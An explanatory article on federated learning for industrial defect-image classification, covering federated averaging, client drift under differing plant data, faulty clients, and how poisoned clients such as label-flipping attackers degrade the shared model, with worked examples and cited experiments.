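# Robustness of Federated Learning to Poisoned or Faulty Clients in Industrial Image Classification

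## What is federated learning, and what does it offer factories?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from several owners without collecting the data in one place. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines the changes and sends the updated model back to the clients, and the cycle repeats. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016 for data on mobile phones, and hospitals, banks and manufacturers have since tried it.

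Factories can use federated learning to train a classifier that detects defects in photographs of parts. Plants that each have only a few pictures of faulty parts can train it together without showing one another the pictures. However, the server never sees the pictures either, so it cannot check whether a client labelled them correctly, whether the client's camera worked, or whether somebody at the site wants to do damage. Robustness means that the shared model stays accurate even when some clients send bad updates.

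### What the cameras check, and why defects are scarce

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. According to *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on federated classifiers, the two main industrial tasks are defect detection, which looks for flaws such as cracks and scratches, and surface analysis, which sorts materials by texture or roughness. Image classifiers can also check assembly. In *Implementing Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, Peres, Manta-Costa and Barata (2023) trained a classifier on pictures from a station that lays beads of structural adhesive, to tell a gap in the bead from excess glue. In *Application of Federated Machine Learning in Manufacturing*, Hegiste, Legler and Ruskowski (2022) used photographs of USB sticks with four labels: plug in order, plug faulty, plug hidden from the camera,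 and no plug in the picture.

Such classifiers need many examples of each fault, and a well-run plant produces few. Manufacturers work to prevent defects, as Peres and colleagues observe, and a single machine may never show every kind of failure in its lifetime. In *InsPLAD*, Vieira e Silva, Felix and colleagues (2023) used a drone to photograph 226 towers along a 500-kilovolt power line in north-eastern Brazil. They marked 28,933 components in 10,607 images but obtained only 402 defect samples, from five of the 17 component types. Most of the other types had none.

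The obvious remedy is to pool images from many sites, but firms resist it. Hegiste and colleagues attribute this to laws and the protection of intellectual property, and Peres and colleagues add disputes over ownership and worries about cybersecurity. Power companies usually keep their inspection images to themselves, possibly to keep a competitive advantage. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on federated projects between organisations for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, and intellectual property came up as a major concern wherever a client's data give it an edge over rivals. Some firms cannot even combine their own data from different regions, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

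### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard procedure, federated averaging, or FedAvg. It trains a neural network, which for this purpose is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each cycle, called a round, has five steps.

1. The server chooses the clients that will take part.
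2. It sends each of them the current parameters, w.
3. Each client trains on its own images. The training program runs a small batch of pictures through the network, measures how far the answers are from the correct labels, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next batch, for an agreed number of passes through the local images.
4. Each client returns its update, Δ, which is the difference between the parameters after training and the parameters it received, along with the number of images it trained on, m.
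5. The server averages the updates, giving each client a weight in proportion to its images, and adds the average to the old parameters.

With n clients in the round and M images among them, the last step is

w(new) = w + (m₁/M)·Δ₁ + (m₂/M)·Δ₂ + … + (mₙ/M)·Δₙ

McMahan and colleagues write it as an average of the trained models, which gives the same result because every client started from the same w. The weights in the average follow from the goal of training, which is to minimize an error rate that counts every image equally, wherever it is stored.

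For example, suppose one parameter is currently 0.50 and three factories return updates for it. Factory A has 600 images and returns +0.10, Factory B has 300 and returns −0.10, and Factory C has 100 and returns +0.20. The average update, weighted by number of images, is 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.05, so the new value is 0.55. The server does this for every parameter in the network and sends the result to the factories for the next round.

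Averaging two neural networks does not generally give a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognising networks on separate sets of 600 images. When the two networks started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a much lower error on the full image set than either network alone. This is why every client starts from the current shared model in step 2. In step 3, each client does a good deal of training before it reports, so FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a scheme in which clients send a single training step each time.

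### A few known partners or millions of phones

There are two kinds of federation, and the difference matters for every question about bad clients. In a cross-device federation, the clients are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues estimate that there may be up to ten billion of them. Only a fraction are online at any moment, and a given device will probably take part only once. In a cross-silo federation, the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100 of them. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) also puts the usual number within a hundred. These clients are almost always available, the server can address each one by name, and they can take part in round after round.

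Factories form cross-silo federations. A bad factory among twenty makes up 5 per cent of the membership and takes part in every round, whereas a bad phone among millions contributes once. However, the factory's partners know who it is. Everyone Kuo and colleagues interviewed described projects that rest on contracts between established partners, with one trusted party running the server. The client organisations interviewed were in healthcare and finance, so these findings may not fully apply to manufacturing.

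Experiments often mix the two types. Liu and colleagues simulate 20 clients, a plausible number of companies, but the server picks 10 of them at random each round, as it would with phones.

### Three public image sets

Companies keep their images private, so most experiments on industrial images use a few public datasets, which researchers divide among simulated clients. Three of these datasets appear repeatedly in research on attacks and defences.

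NEU-CLS, from Northeastern University in China, contains images of surface defects on hot-rolled steel strip. It has 300 greyscale images of 200 by 200 pixels for each of six defect types (rolled-in scale, patches, crazing, pitted surface, inclusions and scratches). Song and Yan note in *NEU surface defect database* that defects of one type can look very different, since a scratch may run in any direction, while defects of different types can look alike, as rolled-in scale, crazing and pitting do. Changes in lighting and material also alter the grey tones. Of the three sets, this is the closest to a production line, but it is small. Liu and colleagues train on 1,260 of the images, which makes 63 per client if 20 clients share them evenly.

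The Kylberg set has 160 images of each of 28 textures and contains no defects. The textures include woven blankets, stone walls, floor coverings, rice, red lentils and lawn grass (Kylberg, 2011, *Kylberg Texture Dataset v. 1.0*). The 160 images of each material are squares cut from four photographs, taken under one light from one direction. Squares from the same photograph can therefore end up in both the training and test images, which makes the test easy. The network that Liu and colleagues trained on this set without any attack reached 99.2 per cent accuracy, against 94.4 per cent on NEU-CLS.

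InsPLAD-fault is the part of the Brazilian power-line collection that records the condition of components, such as rust or corrosion, a missing insulator cap, or a bird's nest. The images come from real outdoor inspections from the air, so they resemble maintenance work more than factory camera images do. Liu and colleagues report 2,250 training and 146 test images in four defect classes, but the whole collection has only 402 defect samples. That leaves at most 256 distinct defects for training, so the rest of the 2,250 must be altered copies or something other than distinct defects. Copying is common with these images; Vieira e Silva and colleagues, for example, expanded a set of 243 faulty training images tenfold by rotating, mirroring, blurring and recolouring them.

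### Do the images stay private?

Factories use federated learning to get a better classifier than each could train alone, and the adhesive test supports this on a small scale. Peres and colleagues divided 372 pictures to imitate three manufacturers. Two had many pictures of one defect and few of the other, while the third had few pictures of any kind. One had only eight pictures of excess glue and did badly alone. The best federated model beat a model trained on all the pictures in one place by 2.39 percentage points. That is about three of the 116 pictures used for checking, and the researchers chose the best training schedule on those same 116, so the result suggests that federated training roughly matched training on the combined data.

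The first advantage of federated learning over pooling data is privacy. The pictures stay on site, which may be reason enough to use it if a firm's contracts or customers forbid sharing them. However, the updates that leave the site are derived from the pictures, and under some conditions an attacker can reconstruct training images from them. McMahan and colleagues argue that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less, but they concede that attacks remain possible. Peres and colleagues state that federated learning alone does not guarantee full privacy. They added random noise during training to hide individual pictures, and accuracy fell as they increased the noise.

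Every partner also receives the finished model, which carries some of what it learned from the other partners' defects, even though the images stay on site. Kuo and colleagues were told that clients with the least or poorest data gain the most from this. As a result, federations tend to form among organisations of similar size.

### Does federation save traffic?

The second promised benefit is efficiency. Liu and colleagues give the cost of transmitting data and the limited computing power of a central server as reasons to federate industrial image classification. We can use their setup to estimate how much data federated training itself transmits. On InsPLAD-fault, they train ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network that has about 11.2 million parameters when built with four outputs. At the usual four bytes per parameter, one copy takes 45 MB. A client downloads one copy and uploads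 another each time it is chosen. With 10 of 20 clients drawn in each of 200 rounds, each client can expect to be chosen 100 times, transferring about 9 GB in total.

| What travels | Amount |
|---|---|
| One copy of the model | 45 MB |
| One client, one round (down and up) | 89 MB |
| One client, whole training | about 9 GB |
| All 20 clients, whole training | about 179 GB |
| All 2,250 training images, uncompressed (128 × 128 pixels, colour) | 0.11 GB |

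Federated learning here moves about 1,600 times as much data as sending every image to the server once. Compressing the images would widen the gap, as would leaving out the altered copies, which the server could make itself. The often-cited saving of 10 to 100 times is in communication rounds, compared with another federated method. McMahan and colleagues proposed federated learning for data that are private or large compared with the model, and a few thousand thumbnails are not large by that measure. Federated learning also moves the computing work from the server to the plants without reducing the total, so each plant needs a suitable machine.

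The comparison reverses when images are large or arrive continuously. An uncompressed full-HD colour picture, the format of the Brazilian drone camera, takes 6.2 MB, so 9 GB holds about 1,400 of them. A camera taking one such picture a second produces that much in 24 minutes. The complete InsPLAD collection would still fall short of 9 GB per client, since its 10,607 pictures, divided among 20 clients, come to 3.3 GB each.

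Fewer rounds also reduce traffic, and a model pretrained on millions of everyday photographs needs fewer. Hegiste and colleagues started their three USB clients from such a model, VGG-19, and got their best result after five rounds. A copy of VGG-19 is 550 MB, much larger than ResNet-18, so each client still transfers 5.5 GB. Five rounds with ResNet-18 would take 0.45 GB per client, about as much as 70 full-HD pictures, but still some 80 times a client's share of the small InsPLAD images.

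Clients can also freeze most of the pretrained network and exchange only its last layers. When Hegiste and colleagues did this, the file shrank to 140 MB but training took about 15 rounds, so the total fell only from 5.5 to 4.2 GB. Accuracy on a type of plug that no client had trained on dropped from 97.4 to 85 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for a model trained centrally on all the images. None of those test plugs was faulty, so the figures measure false alarms but not missed defects. The reduction in data sent would be far greater with ResNet-18, whose last layer has only 2,052 parameters. Exchanging that layer alone for a hundred rounds would take under 2 MB per client, less than the client's images, but accuracy may fall as it did in the USB experiment.

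The amount of data to be sent is unlikely to decide whether most organisations federate with each other. Few of the people Kuo and colleagues interviewed named communication as a major difficulty, and a factory with an ordinary business connection can move 9 GB overnight. The case for federating a small set of defect images rests on the wish to keep them in-house.

### What the server cannot see

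Because the images stay at the factories, the server cannot inspect them. It receives 11.2 million numbers and an image count from each plant, and the numbers do not directly show that a worker labelled scratches as crazing or that a lens was dirty. FedAvg includes them in the average regardless. Suppose that a software error at factory C, in the example above, multiplies its update by a hundred, so that +0.20 becomes +20. C has only a tenth of the images, yet the shared parameter becomes 2.53 instead of 0.55, and all three factories receive the result. The image count also comes from the client. If C reports 9,100 images when it has 100, its weight in the average rises from 10 to 91 per cent.

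McMahan and colleagues noted that clients in a real system might "send corrupted updates" but treated the problem as beyond the scope of their work. Contracts like those Kuo and colleagues describe let the partners penalise a member that breaks the rules, but only if they find out. The averaging step does not check updates before combining them into the shared model.

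## What happens when honest clients differ or malfunction?

A shared model can go wrong even when nobody intends harm. The plants may photograph different products with different cameras, so their updates disagree even though each is right about its own images. Or something may break at one plant and make its update wrong. In both cases the server receives a long list of numbers, and it can detect a fault only if the fault stands out from the normal differences between honest plants.

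### How the plants' images differ

Label skew means that clients hold different mixes of classes. One steel mill may see scratches every day and rolled-in scale once a year, while another sees the reverse. Feature shift means that pictures of the same class look different from plant to plant because the cameras, lighting or materials differ. The USB stick photographs taken by Hegiste and colleagues are a strong example of feature shift. All three clients had a class for faulty plugs, but the fault was a scratch (imitated with small stickers) at one client, a damaged plug at another, and rust at the third. Quantity skew means that some clients have many more images than others.

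Quantity skew does little harm by itself. If all the plants' images are of the same sort, weighting each update by its number of images gives on average the same step as training on the pooled images, as Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026) point out in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*. The match is exact only if each client takes a single training step per round. Size matters when the plants also differ in other ways. The update from a plant with 9,000 pictures of steel gets nine times the weight of the update from a plant with 1,000 pictures of aluminium.

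Feature shift can even help. Tsai and colleagues regard it as variety that a good classifier needs. In a live test of the USB models, the shared model recognised a rusty plug as faulty, while the model trained alone by the client with the damaged plugs classified it as not faulty. The test used only one plug and one camera, so it illustrates the possible benefit more than it confirms it.

Label skew harms training more. Tsai and colleagues simulated 100 clients with 200 images each. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, accuracy fell steadily as each client's mix of classes became more lopsided. On handwritten digits, it fell noticeably only when every client held a single digit. The skew a federation can tolerate therefore depends on how hard the classes are to tell apart, and steel defects are not easy to distinguish.

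### How local training pulls the models apart

The damage arises during local training. *FedTR* (Sathiamoorthy, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes how each local model moves toward the optimum for its own data. Because these optima lie far apart, the average of the models may miss the optimum for all the data together. This is usually called client drift.

In an example with one parameter, w, plants A and B have equally many images. Plant A's error is w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0. Plant B's error is 2(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1 and rises four times as steeply. The slopes are w and 4(w − 1), which cancel at w = 0.8, so training on the pooled images would find that value.

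Suppose each training step moves w against the slope by a tenth of the slope's size. If each plant takes one step per round, FedAvg settles at the optimum, 0.8. If each takes ten, FedAvg moves away from 0.8 even when it starts there. In the first round, plant A's w falls to 0.28 and plant B's rises to just under 1. Their average is 0.64, and further rounds lower it to 0.60.

| Local steps per round | Value at which FedAvg settles |
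|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.53 |
| unlimited | 0.50 |

At 0.50 the combined error is 56 per cent above its minimum. A real network has millions of parameters and no single best setting, so these figures do not apply to it, but the same conflict occurs. The long local training that reduces the number of rounds FedAvg needs also causes the drift.

FedProx, a variant of FedAvg, adds a penalty of (μ/2)(w − w_shared)² to each client's error, which discourages the client's model from moving far from the shared one. In the example, if both plants train until they stop improving, the shared value settles at 0.62 with μ = 1 and at 0.76 with μ = 10, instead of 0.50 without the penalty. A large μ slows training because each plant learns little per round.

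SCAFFOLD, another variant, corrects the direction of the local steps. Each client keeps a record of its own slope at the shared model, and the server keeps the average of these records. In every local step, the client subtracts its own record from its current slope and adds the average. At w = 0.8, plant A's record is +0.8, plant B's is −0.8 and the average is zero, so both corrected slopes are zero and neither plant's model changes, however many steps the plant takes. Each record is as large as the model, which roughly doubles the traffic.

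Both methods still train a single model for all clients. Personalised methods instead give each client its own model, which shares some parts with the other clients' models.

### Four clients, each without one windshield

In *Towards Robust Federated Image Classification*, Hegiste, Legler and Ruskowski (2024) tested a mild label skew on factory-like images. Four clients photographed 3D-printed vehicle cabins that had no windshield or one of four types. Each client lacked a different type. They had between 1,426 and 1,702 training images each, and the cabins differed in colour. Training started from networks pretrained on everyday photographs and ran for five rounds, with each client making 15 passes through its images per round. The server gave all clients equal weight regardless of their image counts, which also prevents a client from gaining weight by reporting more images than it has.

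With four types of network, the researchers compared having clients send their parameters from the last of 15 training passes, as is usual, with having them send those from the pass that had performed best. The main test used 1,722 pictures from all four clients, including types that some clients had never seen. Another test used cabins in new colours.

| Network | Main test: last pass | Main test: best pass | New cabins: last pass | New cabins: best pass |
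|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.5% | 98.9% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| VGG-19 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 97.6% | 99.0% | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 97.8% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 97.3% |

Sending the best pass helped, probably because the local model has sometimes begun to overfit its own pictures by the last pass. ResNet-50 made 19 errors on the main test instead of 44, but the paper gives only one result per setting, with no repeated runs to show how much of the difference is due to chance. The VGG-19 row may contain a copying error, because all four of its scores on the main test are identical, yet the same two models differ by more than two points on the new cabins.

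The shared model recognised all five classes although no client had pictures of all five, which is the paper's more useful result. The paper also claims that federated training beats training on the pooled images, but the comparison is weak. The pooled models reached only 33 to 81 per cent on the main test although they had seen every class and every client's cabins, so something evidently went wrong in training them.

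### One model for all, or one for each plant?

The skew is far stronger in *Adversarial Federated Consensus Learning for Surface Defect Classification Under Data Heterogeneity*, where Cui, Li and colleagues (2024) divided three public sets of steel-strip images among five clients. One was NEU-CLS, another shows seven defect types on hot-rolled strip, and the third, GC10-DET, shows ten on cold-rolled strip. Each client had only 5, 10 or 20 training images, with either two to four defect types or a very uneven random mix of types, depending on the split.

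AFedCL counters drift inside each client. The model has an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a label. During local training, a small extra network learns to distinguish the client's features from those of the shared encoder, while the client trains its encoder to make the two harder to distinguish, which keeps them alike. The client sends back its encoder and the extra network's error but keeps its classifier at the plant. The server gives more weight to clients with a high error, since their features are hardest to tell from the shared ones. Each client then blends shared and local features in a ratio it learns itself.

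| Method | NEU-CLS, 2 types and 20 images per client | GC10-DET, 4 types and 5 images per client |
|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 47.3% | 22.8% |
| FedAvg | 72.5% | 44.9% |
| FedProx | 73.8% | 47.4% |
| Ditto (personalised) | 95.7% | 45.7% |
| FedALA (personalised) | 93.3% | 51.0% |
| AFedCL (personalised) | 96.6% | 56.7% |

AFedCL beat the best competing method by up to 5.67 percentage points, in the GC10-DET case shown in the table. Across all 18 combinations of image set, split and sample size, its typical lead was about two points and its smallest was 0.17. FedProx improved on FedAvg in 14 of the 18, by at most six points. The largest gain came from replacing one shared model with personalised ones, but with five images per client even this sometimes brought almost no improvement.

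A private classifier that has seen two of six defect types cannot reach 96.6 per cent on all six, so the test must have covered only the types that each client already held. A plant with such a model gets better at classifying its own defects but has no trained output for a defect that only its partners have seen so far. The single model in the windshield study did give its clients outputs for their partners' defects. AFedCL also bases a client's weight on a number that the client reports about itself, as FedAvg does with image counts, so a faulty client can gain influence by reporting a large error.

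FedTR shows how one shared model can hurt performance at an individual plant. Sathiamoorthy and colleagues, who first presented the work in 2024, treated two sets of ink-cartridge pictures from HP as two plants with different camera set-ups. Plant 1 had 377 pictures of whole cartridges, some taken at an angle. Plant 2 had 400 pictures of the label alone, taken from above. The model's first task was to find the printed text, as a step toward spotting label defects. Its score is F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of the text that the model finds.

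A model trained only on plant 2's pictures scored 0.907 on that plant's validation set, while the federated model scored 0.719. For plant 1, the score fell from 0.692 to 0.653. Each validation set had only about 40 pictures, but a fall of 0.19 is large. Client drift does not explain most of it, because a model trained on all the pictures in one place scored about the same for plant 2 (0.715). A single model of this kind, trained this way, did not work well for both camera set-ups. FedProx or SCAFFOLD would probably not have fixed this, since they are designed to approach the pooled result, but personalised models might have. On the later task of reading the text, the differences were under one point.

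A compromise is to group similar clients. *Hierarchical Federated Learning with Dynamic Clustering and Adaptive Regularization* (2026) does this for road inspection, where clients differ structurally between groups and more mildly within them. On images from a national road survey, the method classified more accurately than earlier federated methods, especially under extreme skew. With only five factories, however, groups quickly shrink to one or two members.

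### When equipment or software fails

An experiment by Tsai and colleagues shows why a server should keep honest clients with unusual data but exclude faulty ones. When a tenth of the clients held only a few of the classes, excluding them lowered accuracy. When 80 per cent of the clients had wrong labels, excluding them raised accuracy in some of the tests. The server has trouble telling these cases apart, and a rule that discards outliers may exclude an honest plant that makes an unusual product.

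*FedDebug* (2023), a paper on finding faulty clients, lists measurement errors, labelling mistakes, communication problems and labellers' personal biases as sources of faults. *Federated Learning with Unreliable Clients* (2021) also lists noise in the uploaded parameters. Random errors partly cancel when averaged over many images, clients and rounds, but systematic errors add up because they keep pushing the shared model in the same direction.

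| Fault | Effect on the update | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Careless labels | Weakens the push toward the right class and adds noise | Random |
| A misunderstood label | Adds a steady push toward one wrong class | Systematic |
| Dirty or miscalibrated camera | Tunes the network to blurred or pale pictures | Systematic; resembles honest feature shift |
| Corrupted image files | Ties blank or garbled pictures to the labels they carry | Random if the labels vary, systematic if all the files come from one defect's folder |
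| Transmission or memory errors | Adds values that have nothing to do with training | Random |
| Wrong learning rate, scale or sign in the software | Stretches, shrinks or reverses the whole update | Systematic |
| Stale update, trained from an old shared model | Repeats corrections already made, or drags the model back | Systematic if the same plant is always late |

The best figures on camera faults come from generic, satellite and medical images. In *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data*, Li, Funk and colleagues (2024) gave 15 of 20 clients only badly blurred or low-contrast images and tested the shared model on clean ones. With the clients' images otherwise alike, accuracy fell from 90.1 to 78.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, from 94.7 to 67.4 per cent on satellite images of land use, and from 87.7 to 54.8 per cent on microscope images of tissue. Classifying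 steel defects depends on fine texture, as classifying tissue does, so the larger losses are probably the better guide for a factory.

The harm depended heavily on whether a client had any clean pictures left. On CIFAR-10, with a variant of FedAvg called FedNova, accuracy was still 88.9 per cent when four fifths of the pictures at the 15 clients were bad, but 81.5 per cent when all of them were. In a factory, the mild case is a lens that slowly gathers dirt, because the archive still holds years of sharp pictures, and the severe case is a new line whose camera was out of focus from the first day. Blurred pictures were still useful for training, since accuracy was 82.8 per cent when the 15 clients were left out and 88.7 per cent when they were kept at reduced weight.

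In *ASMR*, Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2024) study equipment failure at a minority of clients. They divided the training share of 100,000 microscope pictures of bowel tissue, in nine classes, at random among ten clients, and made three of them malfunction. Adding blood cells, grease spots and similar artefacts to the three clients' training pictures, to simulate an acquisition fault, reduced the shared model's accuracy by 50 to 60 per cent. Random noise in the updates reduced it by 20 to 30 per cent. Reversing the sign of the updates, which the researchers count as an attack but which a programming error could also produce, reduced accuracy to chance level. The researchers chose the strength of the artefacts and the noise to cause losses of about this size, so the results show that three faulty clients in ten can cause such losses, but not how much harm a real dirty scanner would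 do.

ASMR measures how far the angle of each client's model is from those of all the others, ranks the clients by this score and excludes those beyond the largest gap. With three constant artefact clients, it restored accuracy to 93.1 per cent. So did Multi-Krum, an older rule that keeps the updates closest to their neighbours but requires the number of updates to drop to be set in advance. In a second test, four clients malfunctioned, each in a random 75 per cent of rounds, while Multi-Krum still dropped three. All four fail together in 32 per cent of rounds, so a bad update regularly got through. Multi-Krum's accuracy fell to 62.1 per cent, while ASMR's reached 93.4 per cent.

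The design favours ASMR because the random division made all healthy clients alike, so a faulty one stood out. Healthy clients would not be so alike in factories with different products. ASMR also always finds a largest gap, so it would exclude at least one client in each round even if none were faulty. In a federation of four or five, the partners would notice this.

Connection failures seem to do the least harm. *Keep It Simple* (Huang, Sohail and colleagues, 2023) used three to six clients and real images of weeds and wildlife. In the weed experiments, clients dropped out or failed to upload or download the model, and 25 to 100 per cent took part. In the wildlife experiments, the faults were wrong labels and wrong learning rates. The paper concluded that plain FedAvg tolerates unreliable clients surprisingly well.

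A slightly stale update has only a mild effect. Suppose a value in the shared model has moved from 0.50 to 0.55, but a factory with a tenth of the images missed the download and trained from 0.50 to 0.70. If the server averages models, the factory contributes 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.070 to the new value. If the server adds the factory's update of 0.20 to the current value, the contribution is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The difference of 0.005 grows with every round the factory misses.

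### Why a consistent labelling error can equal an attack

Wrong labels are the most likely fault in a defect archive because inspectors have to tell apart classes that look alike. A small share of wrong labels does moderate damage. *Quantifying the Impact of Label Noise on Federated Learning* (2022) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell roughly linearly as the share of randomly wrong labels at every client rose from 0 to 8 per cent.

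When a larger share of labels is wrong, the distribution of the errors determines whether the right class still has the most labels. Suppose a share ρ of one class's labels is wrong in a task with C classes. If the errors spread evenly, each wrong class receives ρ/(C − 1) of the labels and the right class keeps 1 − ρ. The right class stays ahead until ρ reaches (C − 1)/C, which is 83 per cent for six defect types. If all the errors go to one wrong class, the right class stays ahead only until ρ reaches 50 per cent.

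The experiments fit this account. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for training on wrong labels, using 100 clients whose error rates rose evenly from 0 to 40 per cent. Few clients had error rates near 50 per cent, and FedAvg did no worse with errors that always went to one class than with random ones. It scored higher with the one-class errors in five of six comparisons on generic photographs. Tsai and colleagues went further and shifted whole classes to the next label in the list. This did the most damage of the three kinds of mislabelling they tested, and the model failed to learn when seven of ten classes were shifted.

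The effect of wrong labels also depends on whether clients make the same mistakes. In *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave each of 20 clients its own pattern of confusion and made 40 per cent of the labels wrong. On CIFAR-10, nine of the clients put all their errors in a given class into one wrong class, but that wrong class differed between clients. Across the federation, the most common wrong class received only a third of a class's errors, so the patterns partly cancelled. When all clients had the same preferred mistakes and nothing else changed, a model agreed with 11.2 per cent of the wrong labels it had not trained on, up from 4.7 per cent. Accuracy fell only about two points in this test, with training that already used a loss function designed for wrong labels. On a version of CIFAR-10 with natural human labelling errors, the model agreed with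 13 per cent of the wrong labels. On brain scans, a harder task, plain FedAvg correctly identified only 27 per cent of each class on average when each client had its own pattern, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among the five classes. Plants that train their inspectors from the same handbook are likely to share labelling errors.

Under label skew, one plant can hold most of the examples of a defect type, so a consistent labelling error there can mislead the shared classifier. Suppose five plants hold 1,800 images between them, 300 of each of six defect types, as in NEU-CLS. One plant rolls the strip that scratches most easily and has 180 of the 300 scratches. Its inspectors misread the handbook and label them all as crazing. Only 10 per cent of the federation's labels are wrong, but 60 per cent of the scratches are mislabelled, and a classifier that follows the majority will label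 scratches as crazing at all five plants. If the inspectors had chosen wrong labels at random, each of the five wrong types would have received about 36 scratches, and the correct label, with 120, would still have been the most common. The other four plants might still avoid the error if the mislabelled images look different, for example because they come from another camera, since the network can then learn the error for that plant's images alone.

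An attacker who wanted scratches to pass as crazing would relabel the same 180 pictures in the same way. The training and the update would be the same, so a server cannot tell the mistake from the attack by looking at the update. The plant's own checks do not help either, because its test pictures carry the same wrong labels. For real factories, Hegiste and colleagues propose that each client test the shared model on its own images and that training stop once the combined score is high enough. A plant with misfiled scratches would give a lower score to a model that recognises them and a higher score to one that repeats its mistake.

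## How can a hostile client change the shared model?

A hostile client can deliberately make any error that a faulty client makes by accident, and it can also choose which error to make, watch how the shared model responds after each round, and edit its update after training. Corrupting the training images or labels is called data poisoning, and altering the update is called model poisoning. Judging a defence against either requires a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is and what they want, know and control.

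### Who would attack a group of factories?

An employee with access to the image archive could change labels. An intruder could take over the training computer through a supplier, such as the firm that maintains the cameras remotely. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, also consider an attacker who controls only the connection between a client and the server. The partner company itself may be dishonest. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, add that an attacker may bribe participants or enrol fake ones. Fake factories would struggle to join a federation based on contracts, but a break-in at one supplier that serves several plants could give an attacker control of several genuine clients.

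Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give the example of a company that makes a competitor's federated model useless. This is an untargeted attack, which lowers accuracy across all classes. A factory that did this from inside the federation would usually spoil its own classifier too, so it has more to gain from a targeted attack, which causes one chosen error and leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. For example, a maker of steel parts might train a model with its customers, who then use it to inspect deliveries. The maker would profit if the model accepted parts with one kind of scratch. P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, also describe selfish clients, which steer the shared model toward their own data, and free-riders, which send noise or train on very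 few images to get the model without doing the work.

Every attacker knows the shared model because the server sends it out each round. The attacker may also know how the server combines updates, since an operator may publish the rule to win trust, as Fang and colleagues point out. Other clients' images and updates are harder to obtain, but researchers often assume the attacker has them. Fang and colleagues do so to estimate the most harm an attack could do.

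A client can work out part of this information. In the three-factory example, the shared value rose from 0.50 to 0.55. If factory C knows its weight was 0.1, it can calculate that its update of +0.20 accounts for 0.02 of the rise and the other two factories for 0.03. C learns this only after the round, and it cannot tell A's share from B's. With only two clients, the same subtraction reveals the other client's exact update.

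*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who controls a client's images, its training program and settings, and the update it sends, and can change all of these from round to round. The attacker does not control the averaging or the training at honest clients. P V and colleagues also list attacks by the server, but the server is honest in the attacks below.

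### How to measure an attack

Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the shared model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test images targeted by the attacker that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. An untargeted attack works if it lowers main-task accuracy, while a targeted attack works if its success rate is high and main-task accuracy barely changes, so that nobody has a reason to investigate.

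For example, suppose a test set has 540 steel images, 90 for each of six defect types. Before an attack, the model mistakes 5 of the 90 scratches for crazing. Afterwards it mistakes 81, so the attack success rate has risen from 6 to 90 per cent. If the model previously classified the 76 newly misread scratches correctly, main-task accuracy has fallen by 14 percentage points, which the partners would notice. On a production line where one picture in a hundred shows a scratch, the same attack lowers accuracy by only 0.8 points. An error that appears only with a rare trigger may not lower measured accuracy at all, because ordinary test images do not contain the trigger.

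An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the corresponding error rate for an unattacked model. In one test by Tolpegin and colleagues, a model trained without any attack misclassified 200 of 1,000 dog images as cats. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, also found that the success rate can vary widely between training rounds, so the usual figure for the last round may mislead. They propose averaging over the last tenth of the rounds and reporting the variation along with the average.

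### Label flipping

In label flipping, the attacker deliberately relabels images of one class as another, then trains the model as agreed. The inspectors mislabeled the scratches in the same way by mistake. The attack requires no knowledge of the network and no change to the software, so an employee who can edit the image folders could do it.

Tolpegin and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 at random among 50 simulated clients, five of which took part in each of 200 rounds. The malicious clients labelled their dog images as cats. Without an attack, the model recognised 69 per cent of the dogs in the test set. This share fell by 8 points when 10 per cent of the clients were malicious, by 25 points at 20 per cent and by 50 points at 30 per cent. At 40 per cent the model recognised no dogs at all, yet main-task accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images,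 so missing them all lowers accuracy by 6.9 points, but the model probably regained some of that by recognising more cats.

The model stopped recognising dogs although 60 per cent of the dog pictures still had the right label. If only the number of labels mattered, it should have kept recognising them until half the labels were wrong. A likely reason is that a malicious client has no pictures labelled "dog", so its training pushes the network away from that answer for every picture it holds. Tolpegin and colleagues found that the malicious updates stood out in the parameters that feed the output for the relabelled class. However, an honest plant that never sees scratches also pushes the network away from the answer "scratch", so in a real federation an honest client could be mistaken for a malicious one.

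Relabelling can be an effective attack even when the two classes look different. Relabelling airplanes as birds, which the unattacked model rarely confused, often did more damage than relabelling dogs as cats.

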